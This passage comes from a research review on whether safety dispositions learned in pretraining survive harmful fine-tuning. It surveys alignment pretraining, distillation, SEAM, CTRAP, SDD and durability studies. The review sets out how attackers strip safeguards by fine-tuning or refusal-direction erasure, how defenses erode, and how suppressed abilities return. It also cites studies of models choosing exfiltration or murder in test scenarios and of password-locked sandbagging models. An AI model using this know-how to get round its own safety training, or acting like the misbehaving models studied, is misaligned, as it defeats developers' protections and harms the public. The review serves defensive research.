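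They also ran a tampering test, training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment stayed close to its level at the end of post-training and did not move back towards the base model's behavior. This is evidence against elasticity, at least for this kind of training. However, the models generally kept their levels of misalignment whatever text they had been pretrained on, so the test does not show that early safety text made a model more resistant. The training was also harmless, and the paper reports only misalignment for this test, not capability.

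The model trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of the stories, spread throughout pretraining and midtraining, chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after post-training. A model trained on only 500 million tokens of them, in the last 1% of base-model training, did so 15.2% of the time, so an eleventh of the text gave most of the benefit.

The order was the same on scenarios that none of the stories covered, but the gaps were wider. Given only instructions on how to answer, the model with stories throughout chose the misaligned action 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the model with stories at the very end and 21.6% for a model with stories only in midtraining. The last two models saw the same number of story tokens, but stories made up about 1% of the text in midtraining and half of it in the final stage. Concentration or closeness to post-training may therefore matter as much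 as amount, and neither involves learning safety alongside general skills.

Training on the stories made the models slightly less capable. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 0.49 for the ordinary model to 0.45 with stories throughout, and to 0.47 with stories added late. This drop measures the capability given up to make a model safer, not how much an attacker would lose by removing the safety. It may not be specific to safety, because the models trained on stories of misbehaving AI scored 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers could afford only one run per condition, so they could not say how much such scores vary by chance.

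OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to repeat the result in a much more capable model. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They trained copies of it on 340 million tokens of the same stories, one copy on good conduct and another on bad, while a third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training in mathematics, coding and question answering, without any safety training. They scored about the same on science and programming tests.

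On the multiple-choice scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad stories scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model without stories. On tests in which the models worked as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning changed the models' behavior more than the stories had.

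OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that inserting the text earlier might work better. The experiment tested only one kind of text and did not include attacks on the models. It shows that a disposition can hold up on questions close to its training text yet have no visible effect on an agent's behavior. Relying on safety learned early therefore depends on how widely the disposition applies as well as how long it lasts.

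### Giving an ordinary model the same durability

If safety lasts only when it develops alongside a model's general abilities, a model that has already finished ordinary pretraining should not be able to acquire equally durable safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026) tested this by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The teacher was the safety-pretrained model released by Maini and colleagues, and the student was an ordinary pretrained model of the same size and design. The student wrote its own answers to prompts from the safety text, and the researchers pushed its probabilities at each word towards the teacher's. They mixed in ordinary conversations to preserve the student's other abilities.

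They compared the student with an ordinary model that had only standard safety post-training, and fine-tuned all the models on math. Safety scores are averages over four collections of harmful requests, and capability scores are averages over four general tests.

| Model | ASR before math fine-tuning | ASR after | Rise in points | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |
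| Ordinary model with safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| Ordinary model distilled from the teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |

The distilled model kept much more of its safety than the post-trained one and scored just as well on the capability tests. It learned safety after its general abilities, so learning safety early can't be necessary for this added durability. The teacher still did better than its student, so pretraining may give some advantage.

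How well the student's safety survived fine-tuning depended on both the training method and the teacher. When the student learned from answers the same teacher had written, instead of from the teacher's corrections to its own answers, its ASR rose from 0.31% to 15.47% after math fine-tuning, slightly worse than with ordinary post-training. Distilling from a teacher with ordinary safety post-training gave a similar result (1.78% to 15.82%).

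The durability carried over to larger models from another family, though less completely. After math fine-tuning, a distilled Llama model with 3 billion weights had an ASR of 11.57%, compared with 18.74% for its post-trained counterpart. For models with 8 billion weights, the figures were 11.86% and 16.66%. The distilled 8-billion-weight model also scored about two points higher than its counterpart on the capability tests.

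*Can Native Safety Travel?* describes the teacher's low capability as a possible result of safety pretraining, but the comparison is weak evidence for that. Maini and colleagues found that models trained with their safe text scored about as well as a model trained on raw web text, and Sam and colleagues found that models trained on more rewritten text scored slightly higher. The ordinary model in the distillation study probably scored higher than the teacher mostly because its pretraining run was different and longer.

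### Attacks with harmful data

Fine-tuning on math problems tests only well-meant adaptation. The few experiments with harmful examples give a less encouraging picture.

In the distillation study, the researchers replaced part of the math data with harmful answers. The distilled model's safety advantage over the post-trained one shrank quickly as the harmful share grew. On a separate set of harmful questions, the distilled model's attack success rate was 21.40%, against 38.40% for the post-trained model, with no harmful data, and 51.00% against 57.40% when a tenth of the data was harmful. With a fifth or more, the two were about the same. The safety-pretrained teacher was much more resistant, at 23.20% with a fifth of the data harmful and 40.80% with two fifths.

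This is the best evidence so far that safety learned in pretraining resists a deliberate attack. But the teacher is also much less capable than the other two models, and a weak model might be slower to learn anything, including how to give harmful answers. The right control would be a model of similar ability, pretrained the same way on ordinary web text.

*Beyond Safe Data* also tests the same safety-pretrained model more harshly, by fine-tuning it on harmful examples with only a few of its original training examples mixed in as protection. Its ASR rose above 75%, as did that of a model with ordinary pretraining and standard safety post-training that was fine-tuned the same way. With the modified search that avoids the harm marker, the safety-pretrained model's ASR still exceeded 60%. Its advantage seems to hold while most of the fine-tuning data is harmless and to disappear when an attacker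 uses only harmful data.

*Beyond Safe Data* mainly proposes a different kind of safety pretraining, which inserts a brief verdict, safe or unsafe, after each short segment of a document. A model trained on this text learns to judge its own writing as it goes and to stop when the verdict is unsafe. The researchers pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens in this way and continued the practice in post-training.

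For comparison, another model learned to give verdicts only in post-training. Both models withstood harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the model that learned the habit only in post-training soon lost it, while the model that learned it in both stages kept it longer. The comparison is cleaner than most because it holds the behavior constant. But it doesn't separate the effect of early learning from the effect of much more practice, because pretraining with verdicts covered 100 billion tokens of text.

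These results also depended on the developer keeping control of the model. The developer added a few safety examples to any fine-tuning data and set up each conversation so that the model began with a verdict. With these measures, the attack success rate was zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, as with an open-weight model, the rates were 20.75% and 79.50%, respectively. The researchers say that their method fails in the open-weight case.

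Separate verdicts are also unlikely to become entangled with general capability, because the model produces them as an extra step between passages of ordinary writing and can still write those passages if it skips the step. Practicing the step for 100 billion tokens may make the habit strong without making anything else depend on it.

The same paper explains why rewriting dangerous text may not be enough. The researchers trained very small models on texts about an artificial world of invented drugs, so they knew exactly what each model had read. A model trained without any text explaining how to cause a harmful outcome could still work out how from texts about side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, this model gave harmful answers to 43.2% of the relevant requests, and a model trained on rewritten versions of the dangerous texts did so for 62.0%. In these models, the ability to do harm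 came from ordinary knowledge, and only their disposition kept them from using it.

*Alignment Pretraining* also tried to induce emergent misalignment in its models by fine-tuning them on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. All of the models became misaligned, including the one whose pretraining data included stories about well-behaved AI, and no kind of pretraining text consistently protected the models better than the others.

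That test is weak evidence about the proposal to tie misalignment to incompetence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge also rated it above 50 out of 100 for coherence, so the model trained on stories about well-behaved AI could still write coherent answers after it became misaligned. But the count leaves out incoherent answers, the test did not cover skills such as mathematics, and the model's developers had not tried to make incompetence part of the misaligned character.

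### Dose as a rival explanation

Safety can last longer without being tied to anything else. Suppose a model has one number, s, for how strongly it tends to refuse, and an entirely separate number, c, for its capability. It refuses as long as s is above zero. Safety training on n examples raises s to a × n, and each step of later training lowers it by b. The model then stops refusing after

steps = a × n / b

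If a is 0.001 and b is 0.5, safety training on 22,500 examples lasts for 45 attack steps, and training on 65,600 examples lasts for about 131, almost three times as many. The capability c does not appear in the formula, so the model loses no capability when an attacker takes those 131 steps.

In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights safety post-training on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned each version on math problems. Afterward, the attack success rate was 33% for the version with the fewest safety examples and 15% for the version with the most. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so the 18-point gap is about three standard errors. All of the safety training came after pretraining, so the amount alone affected how well it survived fine-tuning.

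Perin and colleagues then made the model more durable without training it at all. Let ΔW be the change that safety training made to the weights, and let P keep only the largest directions of that change. Their method adds a further multiple α of that part:

new weights = base weights + ΔW + α P ΔW

If safety training moved the model by 0.02 along one of these directions, setting α = 1 would bring the total movement to 0.04. In the simple model above, this would be like raising s without adding examples.

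After fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the strengthened model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 7%, compared with 52% for the original. After fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, the rates were 9% and 63%. The method was less effective against another attack, where it reduced the ASR from 84% to 42%. Math accuracy after math fine-tuning was almost unchanged (36.5% against 37.1%).

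Perin and colleagues attribute the improvement to a flatter region around the new weights, where small changes harm safety less. Their method lets a developer make safety more durable through post-training alone. Durability is poor evidence that safety shares structure with general capability, since here it came from exaggerating a change the developer had already made.

The amount of safety text doesn't fully explain the pretraining results either. Sam and colleagues got their safest models with less than the maximum amount, and in *Alignment Pretraining* the same 500 million tokens worked better at the very end than in midtraining. In the distillation study, the same teacher produced a durable or a fragile student depending on the training method. Amount, concentration, closeness to the end of training and method all seem to affect durability. Any of them could do so even if the model stores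 its safe disposition separately from its general abilities.

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to train matched models on the same safety text, in the same amount and concentration, but introduce it at different points in pretraining and, for one model, after pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training one model from start to finish took about 20,000 hours of specialized chip time, or roughly $35,000. Four such models would cost about $140,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that trains frontier models.

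### Persistence and the cost of removal

Even a perfect experiment on timing would answer only half of the question, because it wouldn't show whether removing safety also makes the model less capable. If safety from pretraining lasted twice as long under harmful fine-tuning, with the amount of text held constant, an attacker would need twice as much computing, but the finished model might be just as capable as one whose safety was easy to remove.

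None of the results above include both ASR and capability for a safety-pretrained model after the same deliberate attack. The distillation study's capability scores, for example, come from before the fine-tuning. The experiments therefore show how much further training a safety disposition can survive, but not how removing it affects the model's general capability.

The models that researchers have used most would also make it hard to measure whether removing safety reduces capability. The safety-pretrained teacher in the distillation study scored 26.56% on MMLU and 21.13% on a test of common sense, where guessing would give 25% and 20%. It solved 5.31% of the grade-school math problems. An attack that destroyed all of its knowledge could lower its MMLU score by less than two points, so the loss could look negligible even if safety and capability were completely entangled.

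The models from *Alignment Pretraining* are better suited to this test. They have 6.9 billion weights, and the ordinary version answers 53% of MMLU questions and 35% of the math problems correctly, so a loss of capability could be measured. The researchers have released all the models, which share a design and differ mainly in their training text about AI. Without any new pretraining, someone could remove the good conduct from the model trained with stories throughout and from the model with stories added at the very end, bring both to the same rate of misaligned choices, and compare their test scores. The main limitation is that these models learned to prefer well-behaved actions in multiple-choice scenarios, while an attacker is more likely to want to remove refusal.

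## Training models so that harmful fine-tuning breaks them

Another way to test whether coupling safety to capability can deter an attacker is to couple them deliberately. Several groups have trained models so that later fine-tuning on harmful examples also ruins their performance on everything else. If coupling works as a deterrent at all, it should work in models designed for that purpose.

### The first self-destructing models

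The idea goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They argued that licenses, access agreements and output filters fail once the weights are public, and pointed to Meta's Llama model, which leaked even though users had to agree to terms before downloading it. They wanted the weights to be such a bad starting point for harmful work that an attacker would rather train a new model.

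This goal can be measured. Give an attacker n examples of the harmful task and compare two starting points:

advantage(n) = best score from the released model − best score from random weights

Suppose that after training on 100 examples of a harmful task, an ordinary pretrained model scores 85% and a randomly initialized network scores 60%. The pretrained model then gives an attacker a 25-point advantage for the same amount of data. An ideal self-destructing model would give zero or negative advantage on the harmful task and keep its advantage on all other tasks.

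The method simulates the attack during training. In an inner loop, an attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps. In an outer loop, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the copy would have done worse, while also training the original on a task it should still be able to do. The method tries to make the model bad at the harmful task even after somebody has trained it on that task, whereas earlier methods tried to delete information from the model as it stands.

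In a small experiment, Henderson and colleagues used professional biographies to train BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to recognize a person's profession but not their gender. They first replaced all the pronouns with "they", because otherwise even an untrained network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, which left almost nothing to block. After the training, the model was about as hard to adapt to the gender task as an untrained network at every dataset size they tried. Rehearsing 16 attack steps during training was enough to resist an attacker who took up to 1,000. A simpler method that removed information about gender without any rehearsal made no visible difference.

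Henderson and colleagues noted that a developer has to know the harmful task in advance and collect data for it, and that people might trust the mechanism too much. Although they called the models "self-destructing," their experiment only removed the advantage that pretraining gave the model on one task. They did not try to make the model lose its other abilities, but later researchers did.

### Making the gradients oppose each other

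Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call their method SEAM (it has nothing to do with the test of computer-using agents that has the same name). It takes the interference formula and turns it into a training goal. As before, g_h is the gradient on harmful examples and g_c the gradient on ordinary tasks. The first of SEAM's three terms is the cosine of the angle between them:

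self-destruction term = (g_h · g_c) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_c‖)

Training pushes this towards −1, so that following g_h downhill on the harmful task means climbing uphill on ordinary ones.

Opposed gradients do little damage if the attack is short, so SEAM adds a second term. Suppose the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.5 throughout the attack. Each time the attacker lowers the training loss on harmful examples by one unit, the training loss on ordinary tasks rises by half a unit. Lowering the harmful loss from 3 to 1 would add 1 to the ordinary loss, and lowering it from 7 to 1 would add 3. The second term therefore trains the model to make harmful answers very improbable, so that the attacker has to start from a higher harmful loss. A logarithm keeps this unlearning from growing out of control and ruining the model.

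The third term trains the model to refuse. For each harmful prompt, the researchers collected a refusal from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and trained on the pair. The term also protects general ability. When they left it out, the model scored close to random guessing before anyone had attacked it. The complete objective is a weighted sum:

total = unlearning term + α × refusal term + β × self-destruction term

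The self-destruction term is expensive, because lowering it requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights move, and a model with billions of weights has far too many of these second derivatives to compute. Wang and colleagues estimate the change by moving the weights a tiny distance ε in a chosen direction v and taking the gradient again:

change in g along v ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ)] / ε

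Here θ stands for the current weights. The error provably shrinks as ε does, but in practice too small a value makes the calculation numerically unstable. Even with this shortcut, the term roughly tripled the training time.

The most informative test used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and a dataset covering 14 categories of harm. Wang and colleagues built the defense with seven of the categories and attacked it with the other seven, at five strengths. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers, and capability is the average score on four general tests. All figures are percentages.

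| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack lowered the SEAM model's capability score by about 24 points, leaving it not far above chance. The same attack lowered the undefended model's score by less than 3 points, so nearly all of the loss came from the defense rather than from fine-tuning itself. When Wang and colleagues repeated the training without the self-destruction term, attacks left general scores largely unaffected, which is good evidence that opposing gradients caused the collapse.

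The paper counts an attack as successful if harmfulness ends above 10% and capability above 30%. None of the attacks in its main comparison, which varied the amount of data and the training method, met that standard. The weakest attack in the table does barely meet it, with 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% capability, but the undefended model was more than twice as harmful under the same attack.

Self-destruction doesn't explain all of the protection, either. Under the second attack, harmfulness was already down to 1.5% when capability had fallen only 3 points. The model may have been refusing, or its writing may have broken down in a way that multiple-choice tests don't detect. In another test, a fifth of the attacker's data was harmful and the rest was ordinary. Harmfulness went to 76.6% in the undefended model and 9.5% in the SEAM model, whose capability stayed at 50.8%. Because the SEAM model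 resisted this attack without losing capability, the result is an example of durability rather than coupling.

SEAM has little downside for well-meaning users. After fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, the SEAM model did about as well as the original (17.3% against 18.8% on grade-school math, 43.7% against 40.4% on following instructions). It refused fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous (16% against 24%), and fine-tuning it on sensitive but harmless questions did not make it collapse.

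Wang and colleagues tested SEAM against some attackers who adapt to it, including one who trains on ordinary tasks at the same time, and report that it held up. They leave open how well it would work against an attacker who pursues one harmful task while deliberately preserving general ability. The arithmetic of partial overlap implies that anything short of exact opposition only slows this attacker down. Wang and colleagues also have not tested SEAM on very large models.

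### Collapse on the next step

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, fine-tuned two models that had unlearned harmful material and found that after a few hundred steps both were about as harmful as a model without any defense. They argue that a capable model can use its general ability to learn to pick the harmful behavior up again without the deleted knowledge, so a defense has to take away that ability.

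They do this with a trap that is meant to stay inactive until somebody trains the model on harmful data. The training objective is

L_align(θ) + λ × L_collapse(θ − α g_h)

The first part is ordinary safety training at the current weights θ. In the second part, θ − α g_h is the weights after one harmful step of size α, and L_collapse is low when the model predicts the word "error" whatever the preceding text. Training therefore favors weights where the model behaves normally but one harmful step would move it towards writing only "error". After a real attack, one CTRAP model began a sensible sentence in reply to an offensive question and then repeated "error" until it stopped.

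After attacks on Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, the share of harmful answers was 39.4% with no defense, 32.0% with the best rival defense and 5.2% with CTRAP, averaged over harmful datasets of five sizes. With CTRAP, the share stayed below 3% for the three smallest datasets but rose to 7.2% and 11.3% for the two largest, which may be an early sign of the trap weakening. Results on a Llama and a Qwen model were similar. After fine-tuning on harmless tasks, the defended models did as well as undefended ones on math and scored within a point of them on two classification tasks. Adding the trap made safety training 2.8 times slower.

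The evidence that the models collapsed is weaker than the evidence that they gave fewer harmful answers. Yi and colleagues do not report general test scores after a harmful attack in their main results. They plot the collapse loss during the attack and interpret its sharp rise as a sign that the collapse was triggered, but by their own definition a collapsing model should have a low collapse loss. The plot may show some other quantity, but as described it doesn't support the claim.

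The trap also depended on how well the simulated step matched the real attack. At the best value of α, 2.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.4% to 12.2% at the other four values. Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that fine-tune models for customers. These companies control how the training runs, but someone who has downloaded the weights can choose a step of any size.

### Irrelevant answers

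*SDD* trains a model to respond to harmful prompts with well-written but irrelevant answers. Its dataset pairs each of about 8,000 harmful prompts with an answer to some other question. For instance, a request for ways to bully a child online is paired with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A similarity check rejects answers that happen to be relevant, such as a chemistry lesson for a question about bombs. The model then trains on the pairs in the usual way, without gradients of gradients or a simulated attacker. In one variant, it also learns to state a refusal before giving the irrelevant answer.

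An attacker's training raises the probability of harmful answers and lowers the probability of whatever the model said before. An ordinary model would have refused, but this one gave good, fluent answers, so the attack should damage its ability to write good answers in general. That last step is doubtful, because the model could learn to stop talking about Rowling when somebody asks about bullying and still write good biographies. The paper's theorem shows only that fine-tuning lowers general performance under *some* settings of the quantities in a simplified model, and doesn't establish that a real language model has those settings.

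The experiments support the idea better than the theory does. After attacks of three sizes, an undefended Llama 2 chat model gave answers with the highest harm rating to between 50% and 80% of prompts, while the SDD version gave none. After an attack, the SDD version's score on MMLU fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, and its score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 33.0% to 13.8%. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer and had not just forgotten the science.

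The SDD paper doesn't give the undefended model's general scores after the same attack. In the SEAM experiments, harmful fine-tuning lowered the undefended Llama's score by only about 3 points, so the defense probably caused most of SDD's 18-point drop on MMLU. However, the two studies used different data and attacks.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Each of these papers reports that earlier defenses fail under its tests and that its own holds. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues warned against taking such results at face value. They retested two well-known defenses, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. TAR, the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, builds on Henderson and colleagues' rehearsal, and its developers had presented it as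 the first to survive the rigorous attacks they considered. According to *A Few Steps Further*, Qi and colleagues could overturn the original conclusions by changing details such as the random seed, the training software, the prompt format or the fine-tuning data. The SDD experiments also cast doubt on TAR. After the smallest attack, a model protected by TAR gave answers with the highest harm rating to 57% of prompts, compared with 50% for the undefended model.

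*A Few Steps Further* examines what happens if the attacker simply keeps fine-tuning. It first sorts fifteen defenses by what they try to deny the attacker. Twelve are anchoring defenses, which try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. They include TAR, the strengthening method of Perin and colleagues and, despite its name, the original self-destructing model. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, are self-destruction defenses, which let the attacker succeed but try to make the resulting model useless.

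The paper's argument that all fifteen defenses should erode doesn't depend on that division. Some defenses protect the model against changes up to a certain size, and some scramble the activations that harmful text produces when the defense is applied. Others, including CTRAP, train against a short simulated attack. SEAM and SDD tie harmful learning to general damage to the model. In every case, the defender sets the protection before release, nothing maintains it afterward, and enough training can move the weights out of the region where it works.

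The researchers then built six of the defenses (CTRAP, SDD and four anchoring methods) into four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through a set of only harmful examples. At 21 points along the way, the researchers scored answers to 1,000 harmful prompts with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request. They measured capability with 600 questions from four general tests.

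In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with rises from 0.022 to 0.520 and a mean of 0.372. Counting runs doesn't distinguish small rises from large ones, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. After three passes, the defenses had made practically no difference to how harmful the model became on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the undefended model ended at 0.528 and the six defended ones between 0.515 and 0.527.

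The table gives the runs at the highest learning rate for which the paper states both measures.

| Defense and model | Type | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Self-destruction | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Anchoring | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Anchoring | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Anchoring | At most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

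CTRAP did make the attack damage Zephyr, an open chat model. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, and capability fell by 7.3 points, which is more than the chance error (about 2 points for each score). But the model still answered half of the general questions correctly, so it hadn't collapsed. The defense also left everyone else with a less capable model, since the undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 at release, 9 points above the CTRAP version. In this case, installing the defense reduced capability more than the attack did.

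SDD did much better in its original tests, where the SDD version of Llama 2 chat gave no answers with the highest harm rating after attacks of up to 100 examples. On Llama 3.1, the SDD model ended up as harmful as one with no defense. The two tests used different models and different measures of harm, and StrongREJECT, the measure used on Llama 3.1, also gives credit to partly useful answers. The much longer attack on Llama 3.1 probably also explains much of the difference.

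VAA, an anchoring defense that isn't meant to make a model collapse, had the largest fall in capability in the table. On Qwen3 it lost 20 points as harmfulness rose. On Zephyr it is the one clear success in the study, with harmfulness never above 0.069 at any learning rate, but that model had started 24 points below the undefended one. With Vaccine, the attacked model became both more harmful and better at the general tests. So a drop in capability during an attack doesn't show that safety was coupled to capability, and a defense built for coupling doesn't guarantee a large drop.

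The study has several limits. Each run used a single random seed, all the attacks drew on one collection of harmful examples, and the researchers had used the same general questions to choose settings for four of the six defenses. The attacks lasted only three passes, so VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold up against longer ones. The attacker also made no effort to preserve general ability, and a more careful one would probably have lost less.

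SEAM, the most elaborate attempt at coupling, was not among the six, so it has not had a test of this kind. Wang and colleagues' standard attack used about 1,000 harmful examples, compared with 27,000 in *A Few Steps Further*, counting repeats. However, their strongest version took larger steps, so neither attack is harsher in every respect. The argument about local protection applies to SEAM as much as to the others, but the 72 runs are not evidence about SEAM.

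All three self-destruction methods also assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model. Erasing the refusal direction doesn't follow the harmful gradient, so it might not trigger self-destruction that depends on that gradient. To defend against this kind of edit, *INSEP* (2026) aims to make harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart along the refusal direction, so that an attacker can't find a clean direction to erase.

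### What this implies for safety learned in pretraining

SEAM settles one point in favor of the entanglement argument that was previously open to doubt. It shows that a language model can be trained, with hardly any loss in ordinary use, so that learning to be harmful destroys its general ability.

SEAM needed an explicit training goal to make the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples oppose each other, though. Wang and colleagues also plotted the gradients of their undefended Llama model for 100 batches of each kind, and the two sets overlapped. They pointed in opposite directions only in the SEAM model. If the entanglement argument is right, the gradients should oppose each other before any attack, but this ordinary model showed no sign of that. The plot is a limited test, because it covers one block of weights and leaves out the direction along which the two kinds of gradient differed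 most in every model. The model had also learned its safety in post-training, where supporters of the argument don't expect much opposition. Making the same measurement on the models from *Alignment Pretraining* would bear directly on their claim and wouldn't require an attack.

The erosion of CTRAP and SDD is some evidence against natural coupling. Both methods optimize for coupling, which ordinary pretraining does not, yet their protection wore off within three passes through the data. But both add their traps in a brief stage at the end of training, and each trap held only near the released weights. If safe behavior and general skill developed from the same features over trillions of words, the link might extend much further from the starting point. None of the 72 runs tested such a model.

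The undefended models in these experiments raise a harder problem for supporters. After the strongest attack, the ordinary Llama model in the SEAM tests was very harmful and had kept nearly all of its capability. It has the same design and number of weights as the SEAM model, so weights that are both harmful and capable exist for that design. SEAM trains its model so that the most direct route to those weights ruins it, but an attacker who finds another route can still reach them. Strict entanglement would mean that no such route exists, which this training can't establish.

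## What it costs to restore lost capability

If an attack damages a model, the effort needed to repair it depends on how the model lost its abilities. A pianist who plays badly on purpose can play well again at once. A pianist with an injured hand needs weeks of practice, and one who never learned the piece needs the score and time to study it.

An ability is suppressed if a language model's weights still support it but the model doesn't use it. It is damaged if training or editing has changed weights it depends on. Knowledge can also be missing because the developer kept it out of the training text. Removing safeguards can suppress or damage an ability the model has learned, but can't by itself put the model in the same position as one that never learned it.

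The best measurements of recovery come from models that lost an ability for reasons other than the removal of their safeguards. The figures for missing knowledge still give a rough upper limit, because restoring what a model once knew should take no more training than teaching it the same thing from scratch.

### Suppressed ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately hid abilities in models to find out whether a developer testing for dangerous skills could miss one that a model doesn't show. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back.

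On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a math problem, a single good example was often enough to restore most of the lost capability. One example can't teach a model to program, so the skill must still have been in the weights. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorize. Training on one group of problems also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

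When the examples were often wrong, or when the locked model couldn't imitate them well, it stayed below its full ability no matter how many examples it was given. Examples from a weaker Llama model raised the locked models above the Llama model's level, but not to their own full ability.

An attacker can therefore restore a suppressed ability with almost no effort. Some of the abilities that models lose when their safeguards are removed are probably only suppressed. For example, the fine-tuned Qwen models that answered open questions with a single letter had probably not lost the ability to write sentences. But Greenblatt and colleagues knew that the abilities in their models were intact, because the password still brought them out. An attacker who has edited a model has no such check and can't tell in advance how much of the lost ability is only suppressed.

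### Damaged ability

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) give the most detailed account of damage and repair in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They worked with Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. To make it less inclined to act in its own interest, other researchers had trained it on answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus that approached each question through a philosophy of impermanence. De la Fuente and Conmy repeated that training and measured its effect on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, and on how often the model chose murder or exfiltration (secretly moving data out) in staged scenarios.

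| Training | GPQA | Misbehavior in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's answers, then the original model's own answers to general questions | 71% | 41% |
| Both kinds mixed from the start | 69% | 4% |

Training on Claude's answers lowered the model's GPQA score by 22 points. Part of the drop came from unfinished responses. In one version, only about 71% of responses ended in a recognizable answer, compared with about 98% for the original model, and a longer response limit would not have helped. But the trained models also did worse on the questions they completed, so some of the drop looks like a real loss of capability.

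Whether further training repaired the loss depended on which model wrote the training answers. When the researchers added Qwen's own answers to 2,956 general questions to the training mix, the model scored 72% on GPQA. When they instead used answers to the same questions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, it scored 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

Using a stronger teacher did not solve the problem. In tests on a small Qwen model, training on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its GPQA score from about 73% to between 57% and 60%. Training on a larger Qwen model's reasoning left the score at 68% or 69%, about the same as training on the small model's own reasoning. De la Fuente and Conmy conclude that the answers have to be close to what the model would write itself, but they did not vary closeness separately from the choice of teacher.

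These results support the critics' claim that ordinary training restores capability without restoring safety. The repaired model in the third row regained its full GPQA score, and its misbehavior returned to the original level. However, the original model also misbehaved in these scenarios, so training on its answers may have moved the whole model back toward its original state, an effect like elasticity. The capability loss here came from safety training, and a loss caused by an attack might respond differently to retraining.

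De la Fuente and Conmy also gave this later, harmless training to two finished versions of the model. One had learned its good conduct only from Claude's answers, and the other had first gone through midtraining on synthetic documents about the same philosophy. GPQA scores recovered in both. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, and the version with midtraining had lost 39%. Each version had only one run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but good conduct survived better when training for it began earlier. That earlier training did not prevent GPQA from recovering, so the result is evidence of durability and not of entanglement.

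### Knowledge the model never learned

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded 8% to 9% of documents. Accuracy on harmless stand-in questions about the subject, which the model had to complete without seeing the possible answers, fell from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The average on four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

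The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training defenses. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid those post-training defenses, but the filtered models learned nothing about the missing subject from it.

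Measured against pretraining, the attack was small:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055% of the tokens

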